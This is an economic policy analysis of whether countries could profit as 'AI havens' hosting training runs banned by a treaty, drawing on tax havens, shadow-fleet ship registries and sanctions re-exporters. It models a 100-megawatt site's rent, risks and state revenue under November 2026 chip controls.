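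Most crude tankers are larger than 10,000 tons and may pay more than the published fee of $435. Suppose a tanker carried 700,000 barrels that each earned $5 more because the ship could avoid sanctions. The published fee would be about 0.01% of the customer's $3.5 million gain from that voyage. A fee 100 times as high, $43,500, would be about 1.2%, and 100 ships paying it would bring Cameroon $4.35 million. The shadow fleet carries nearly 70% of Russia's seaborne crude and earns the Kremlin an estimated $85 billion a year, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, so its operators could afford far higher fees.

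Shipowners don't have to pay a registry a premium because other flags are always available. Splash247's *Shadow fleet shines light on fast-growing Gabon ship registry* reports that Gabon's fleet doubled in a year, mostly with ships leaving the registry of St Kitts and Nevis. When Western governments put pressure on Panama, The Gambia and Gabon, ships moved to Cameroon and Sierra Leone. Some have since moved to Russia's own flag. A government that wanted an unlawful AI model could similarly fall back on its own data centre, but that would be far more expensive than using its own flag.

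Some flag sellers are fraudsters, not states. Lloyd's List's *Massive fraudulent flag operation linking over 20 separate fake sites uncovered* counts at least 50 websites that issue ship or crew certificates with no authority from the governments they name. A fake Malawian registry had four ships when the shipping newspaper exposed it, and less than a month later it had 40 tankers, all under sanctions. No country's treasury received the fees. Forgery would be a much smaller problem for an AI haven, because a developer needs a real building that police will leave alone. Permission to train should therefore hold its price better than a flag.

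Even genuine registries often send part of their income abroad. ISS Africa's *African ship registries* explains that private companies frequently run them for governments. The Cyprus-based firm MDIR Services manages the Gambian registry, according to The Alkamba Times' *Gambia's Ship Registry Under Fire*, and Gabon's administrator has offices in the United Arab Emirates, Mumbai, Piraeus and Hong Kong. Intermediaries in Türkiye, Montenegro and Georgia allegedly forged Cameroonian officials' signatures to issue certificates themselves. The state still faces the penalties. The European Union gave Cameroon a "red card" in 2023 for letting its flag cover illegal fishing, and in 2024 the United Arab Emirates banned Cameroonian-flagged ships from its waters.

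Countries that re-export Western goods to Russia seem to have kept more than the registries did, but the evidence is indirect. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that prices of re-exported goods rose by about 5%. If Russian buyers of these goods would otherwise have paid the 27% rise on other goods, firms in the intermediary countries kept at most 19% of the benefit (5 ÷ 27). This calculation treats two different sets of goods as substitutes. The estimate for strategic goods is too uncertain for the same calculation.

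The states would get much less. If the whole 5% were profit, a state taxing it at 10% would collect about 2% of the buyers' benefit. Chupilkin and Javorcik found that some goods never reached Armenia, Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan, and those goods can't have brought much work to local warehouses or drivers either.

| Haven | Customer's benefit | What the haven receives | Haven's share |
|---|---|---|---|
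| Tax havens, 2015 | about $194bn of tax avoided | about $39bn of tax | about 20% |
| Cameroon's flag on a tanker | $3.5m per voyage (assumed) | $435, or $43,500 if fees are 100 times as high | 0.01% to 1.2% of one voyage's gain |
| Re-export countries, ordinary goods for Russia | avoiding a price rise of about 27% | price rise of about 5% | at most 19%, nearly all to private firms |

### Which countries would become AI havens

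A country with little to lose gains the most from hosting. Laffitte, like earlier theorists including Slemrod and Wilson, argues that an offshore sector draws people and money away from the rest of the economy. Tax havens are small, in this account, because a small country loses little this way and can gain as much from foreign customers as a large one. In his estimates, stronger demand from nearby high-tax countries made a very small country much more likely to become a haven, but had no effect on countries larger than the smallest quarter. A small AI haven would also lose less from retaliation, because it has less trade. But a one-gigawatt data centre would use more electricity than most countries of under a million people generate, so the smallest tax havens couldn't host large runs.

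Tax havens also tend to be well governed. Dharmapala and Hines estimate that for a typical country of under a million people, raising the quality of government from Brazil's level to Portugal's increases the chance that it is a tax haven from 24% to 63%. Low taxes attract much more American investment to well-governed countries than to badly governed ones, probably because investors expect well-governed countries to keep their promises. A developer that feared a price rise halfway through a run, or the theft of its model, would have even more reason to choose a well-governed host.

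Such countries also tend to give way to foreign pressure. When the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, campaigned against uncooperative tax havens, 33 places outside the organisation promised to share information, and by 2004 only five still refused. Many of the promises depended on OECD members sharing information too, so the havens may have given up little by making them. But a well-governed country with ordinary trade to protect would probably also sign a treaty on AI training, or obey it without signing.

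Countries already under heavy sanctions have the least to lose from hosting forbidden runs, but they would have to buy smuggled chips, and the smugglers would take most of the premium. To keep the premium, a host country would need lawful access to chips, enough electricity, a government that clients trusted, and a willingness to risk its trade with the United States.

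## How much could a host country earn?

A 100-megawatt site that charged excluded buyers 70% more than the ordinary rental price would earn about $385 million a year in economic rent if it could buy its chips at the ordinary price. With smuggled chips, the same site would lose about $1.1 billion a year. The host government would probably collect less than $100 million of the $385 million, and a second site of the same size could eliminate the economic rent at both.

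### The size of the site

The estimate uses one formula:

annual economic rent = chips × hours × utilisation × (price to excluded buyers − compliant price) − extra costs − expected losses

This estimate includes only income above the compliant price, because investors could put the same money into an ordinary data centre and earn that price without breaking any rules.

The number of chips depends on electricity. Nvidia lists its own B300 server at 14.5 kilowatts, with a maximum of 15. That leaves out cooling and other overheads. The industry measures these with a ratio called PUE, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52, or 1.36 if large sites count for more than small ones. New large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. A haven's site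 would be new, but it might be built in a hurry and in a hot climate, so 1.36 seems reasonable.

100,000 kW ÷ (14.5 kW × 1.36) ≈ 5,070 servers

Rounding down to 5,000 servers gives 40,000 chips. If clients pay for 80% of the hours:

40,000 × 8,760 × 80% ≈ 280 million GPU-hours a year

That is more hours than Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4, and each B300 does more work per hour than the H100s in that estimate.

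The compliant price of $4 per GPU-hour is close to what multi-year B300 contracts cost in 2026. It is also close to the cost of providing the service. A permitted operator's cost is $2.76 per GPU-hour at constant use and $3.45 at 80% utilisation, which leaves 55 cents of the $4 for the building, staff and profit.

At nearly $40 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost about $4 billion to build. Servers at $550,000 each would account for $2.75 billion of that. Other sources give a lower legal price per server. The vendor page iFactory's *NVIDIA DGX B200 vs B300* gives $300,000 to $350,000. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) derives an average of $350,000 to $450,000 from Indonesian and Malaysian trade statistics, which also include ordinary servers. A lower legal price would mean a larger premium on smuggled chips.

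### Three prices and two ways to buy chips

In the first case, excluded buyers pay no premium. This assumption slightly favors the host, because in 2024 small Chinese providers charged 40% less than American ones for the same chips. The second case uses a premium of 70%, close to the 72% by which Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose for Russia relative to other countries. The third assumes that Bloomberg's estimate for the disputed Moonshot contract, 4.5 times the American rate, is correct.

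Extra costs come to an assumed $200 million a year. According to Stan, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it provides no support to the companies in the Moonshot documents. A haven should expect the same treatment. If a server without support is worth a fifth less, as assumed for smuggled servers, the loss is $110,000 per server, or about $140 million a year for the site when spread over four years. The other $60 million is a guess at the cost of lawyers, guards and moving money through intermediaries.

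Suppose the host has a 10% chance each year of losing the site through seizure, forced closure or sanctions that stop it from operating. If the site's value falls evenly to zero over four years, it is worth $2 billion on average, so the expected loss averages $200 million a year.

Smuggled chips raise the cost of the site and the loss if it closes. At the September contract price of $1.51 million per server, 5,000 servers cost $4.8 billion more than at the ordinary price, or $1.2 billion a year over four years. The site's average value rises to $4.4 billion, and the expected loss from closure rises to $440 million a year.

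| Per year | No premium | 70% premium | 4.5 times the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $4.00 | $6.80 | $18.00 |
| Income from the premium | $0 | $785m | $3,924m |
| Extra costs | −$200m | −$200m | −$200m |
| Expected losses | −$200m | −$200m | −$200m |
| **Rent, chips at the ordinary price** | **−$400m** | **$385m** | **$3,524m** |
| Extra cost of smuggled chips | −$1,200m | −$1,200m | −$1,200m |
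| Extra expected losses | −$240m | −$240m | −$240m |
| **Rent, smuggled chips** | **−$1,840m** | **−$1,055m** | **$2,084m** |

With no premium, the operator would do better renting to ordinary customers. At 70%, the result depends entirely on where the chips come from.

The last column is the least credible. At $18 per GPU-hour, the site would have to sell $5 billion of compute a year, enough for more than two large training runs at $2.25 billion each. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July to fund all its operations. If the contract in the documents runs for three to five years, as seems likely, the premium was between 40% and 160%. If chips cost the ordinary price, those premiums would earn the host about $50 million to $1.4 billion a year.

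At the early-December price of $3.24 million per server, the extra cost of the chips would rise to about $3.4 billion a year, and the host would lose about $510 million even at a rent of $18.

### How hosts, banks and chip sellers reacted in November 2026

The 10% chance of losing the site is an assumption. The best available evidence of how quickly a host's business partners leave when the US government objects is what happened in the weeks around the remote-access rule.

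Nvidia's 51% non-Chinese quota came in early November, before the rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the quota as a share of revenue. After the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips went further, telling cloud operators they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity was going to Chinese companies, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The rule only requires a licence, and only above a threshold.

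Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order.

Malaysia sided with Washington at once. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply with the US chip rules and the government would inform all 117 approved projects (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). He also said Malaysia had received no evidence of its tenants re-exporting chips illegally. Six days later, after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, the government advised operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them services (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*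 (2026)).

Malaysia had a lot of investment to protect. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit (roughly $15 billion), compared with 38 billion from China.

But complying was costly too. Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32% of live data-centre capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries is linked to China through its owners or tenants. The figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's contracted future capacity "may not happen".

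Banks responded within days. Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms about chip exports to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a supplier to ByteDance (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*). By 29 November, four loans worth $7.8 billion in total faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although nobody had reported a cancellation (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). Bridge's loan was the largest, at $6.6 billion. One bank dropped out of a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, and a private credit fund withdrew from a $300 million loan for a Thai data centre (CFi.CN, 2026, *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停*).

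Nvidia is helping to develop Zankore, an Indonesian cloud company, but that has not protected the company from its banks' scrutiny. Zankore signed a loan of up to $3.1 billion in September but has not drawn any of the money, and its banks are asking whether chips can lawfully be shipped to Indonesia and used there (AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026)). Lenders are also asking whether a site in South Korea for the Chinese company Xiaohongshu needs a licence, though South Korea is not among the five countries named in the rule.

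Operators with spare capacity offered it to buyers in Western Europe as well as the United States, according to Stan.

Not every host would necessarily give way, since these countries had a lot of lawful business to lose and lenders haven't left the region. Borrowers in Asia Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025, and bankers told Reuters that such loans could still be lucrative with the right borrowers. But hosts not accused of breaking any rule lost deliveries, loans and tenants in about two weeks. A host that openly defied a treaty could expect to lose its chip supply almost immediately. The ordinary-price rows of the table therefore apply only to chips already on site, and so to one generation of hardware.

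### Pricing the risks

The table below gives the yearly cost of each risk for a site that buys chips at ordinary prices and charges a 70% premium. The $385 million already accounts for the first three risks.

| Risk | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the site | 10% chance of losing $2bn | $200m |
| No service or software support | servers worth a fifth less | $140m |
| Lawyers, guards, payment problems | a guess | $60m |
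| No replacement chips | 5% of servers fail each year for good | $180m |
| More expensive loans | 5 percentage points more on $2.8bn | $140m |
| Idle capacity | clients pay for 60% of hours, not 80% | $460m |

If a site loses 5% of its servers a year and doesn't replace them, it has on average 10% fewer GPU-hours to sell over four years. Each lost GPU-hour costs the host $6.80 in sales and saves it about 25 cents of electricity. Replacing a server on the grey market would cost $1.51 million.

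The higher interest partly overlaps with the first row, because lenders charge more when they fear the site will close. Adding both in full would overstate the cost. But a host might also get no loan at all, and would then have to raise $4 billion from its own investors before it had a client.

Idle capacity is the most expensive risk in the table. The rent disappears once utilisation falls from 80% to about 63%, and a haven with a few large clients could lose that much business at once. At $6.80 per GPU-hour, the site would sell about $1.9 billion of compute a year. The $150 million Indonesian deal that Moonshot scrapped, according to The Information, would equal only 8% of that. Manoj Purush, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, told Reuters that an operator that loses a major customer might still have to pay for reserved power, construction work and interest. If the site stood empty for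 a year, the lost sales would equal nearly five years of rent.

### The chance of closure that wipes out the rent

The rent falls to zero when expected losses equal everything else the premium pays for:

break-even chance per year = (income from the premium − extra costs) ÷ average value of the site

For the 70% premium with ordinary-price chips:

($785m − $200m) ÷ $2,000m ≈ 29%

| Premium and source of chips | Left after extra costs | Average value of site | Break-even chance per year |
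|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, ordinary price | $249m | $2.0bn | 12% |
| 70%, ordinary price | $585m | $2.0bn | 29% |
| 160%, ordinary price | $1,594m | $2.0bn | 80% |
| 4.5 times the US rate, ordinary price | $3,724m | $2.0bn | over 100% |
| 70%, smuggled | −$615m | $4.4bn | none |
| 4.5 times the US rate, smuggled | $2,524m | $4.4bn | 57% |

These percentages are too high because a site likely to close will probably close early, when it is still worth more than half its cost. Calculating the 70% case year by year lowers the break-even chance to about 22%. A site facing that risk has just over a one-in-three chance of lasting four years.

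If clients paid 4.5 times the American rate, the premium would repay the whole $4 billion in 13 months, so no realistic risk of closure would deter an investor who had bought chips at ordinary prices. Treaty members would have to stop the site from opening or stop clients from paying that much.

In the 70% case, they would only have to persuade investors that the yearly chance of closure was closer to one in four than one in ten. The November rule may have done that for Chinese business in Southeast Asia without closing any data centres.

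### What the state would collect

A 20% tax on the rent, about the share of avoided tax that tax havens keep, would raise $77 million a year in the 70% case. A licence fee of $1 per GPU-hour would raise $280 million, but it would leave the operator only $105 million and cut its chance of breaking even from 29% to 15%. In the most favourable case, a 20% tax would raise $705 million.

The table compares these sums with annual government revenue, which in recent years was roughly $0.8 billion in Seychelles, $1.3 billion in the Cayman Islands and $10 billion in Iceland.

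| State's income per year | Seychelles | Cayman Islands | Iceland |
|---|---|---|---|
| $77m (20% tax, 70% premium) | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| $280m ($1 licence fee) | 35% | 22% | 3% |
| $705m (20% tax, 4.5 times the US rate) | 88% | 54% | 7% |

The money would matter most to the states least able to supply the electricity. At full power, the site would use about 860 gigawatt-hours a year, more than Seychelles and at least as much as the Cayman Islands. Iceland generates more than 20 times that amount, but the tax would barely change its budget.

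A modest penalty could cancel the state's gain. Offshore finance supplied a third of the Cayman government's tax revenue in 2020, and the same share of today's revenue would be very roughly $430 million a year. If sanctions on local banks cut that by 18%, the government would lose $77 million, its entire gain. In Malaysia, if workers, suppliers and the treasury kept a tenth of the $15 billion of American investment approved in nine months, losing that investment would cost the country $1.5 billion, almost four times the site's entire rent.

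Treaty members could also pay the host to refuse. A payment of $77 million a year would replace the government's income in the 70% case, and $385 million would compensate the operator as well. Both amounts are much less than the $1.5 billion cost of a single frontier training run. But paying one country would encourage others to threaten to open their own sites.

### Which input matters most

Starting from the $385 million case, the next table changes one input at a time.

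| Input | Range | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a server | $550,000 to $3.24m | $385m to −$3,650m |
| Premium | 0% to 350% | −$400m to $3,524m |
| Utilisation | 60% to 100% | −$74m to $844m |
| Compliant price, with a 70% premium on top | $3.09 to $7.19 | $206m to $1,011m |
| Yearly chance of losing the site | 0% to 30% | $585m to −$15m |
| Cooling and other overheads | ratio of 1.52 to 1.3 | $349m to $409m |

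The chip price and the rental premium affect the earnings estimate far more than any other input, and they have the weakest evidence. Nobody has published a price for 5,000 smuggled servers, and the only reported rental premium well above 100% comes from a contract that the alleged customer disputes. An order that large would probably push up the smuggled price, because it is 39 times the 128-server minimum that one supplier sells.

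When the compliant price is high, the host can also earn less from excluded buyers than from ordinary customers. The row above assumes that excluded buyers always pay 70% more than everyone else. If they would pay no more than $6.80 per GPU-hour while ordinary customers paid $7.19, the late-November reading on Liquid Compute's index, the host would earn 39 cents less per GPU-hour by serving them. Some Asian operators seem to have faced a similar choice in November, when the scarcity that raised American rents gave them somewhere else to sell.

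### When more sites open

These estimates all assume that one new site doesn't change the price. But a host with 40,000 chips to rent out would have to offer some clients a discount, and each additional site would lower the price further. Suppose that each doubling of capacity halves the premium per GPU-hour, and that each site's costs stay the same.

| Sites of 100 MW | Rent per site, starting from a 70% premium | Rent of all sites together | Rent per site, starting from 4.5 times the US rate | Rent of all sites together |
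|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $385m | $385m | $3,524m | $3,524m |
| 2 | −$8m | −$15m | $1,562m | $3,124m |
| 4 | −$204m | −$815m | $581m | $2,324m |
| 8 | below −$204m | below −$815m | $91m | $725m |

Under this assumption, clients pay the same total premium however many sites there are, while the hosts' costs grow with each one. A host with no rivals would earn most by building only one site. Rival hosts would keep building as long as their own sites made money. Even in the most favourable case, competition would remove the rent at about ten sites, or one gigawatt.

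If each doubling cut the premium by only a quarter, two sites starting from a 70% premium would earn $189 million each. Their combined $377 million would be slightly less than one site would earn alone. Four sites would earn about $166 million in total.

Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, so converting one gigawatt, less than 5% of that, to forbidden training would be enough to eliminate the rent.
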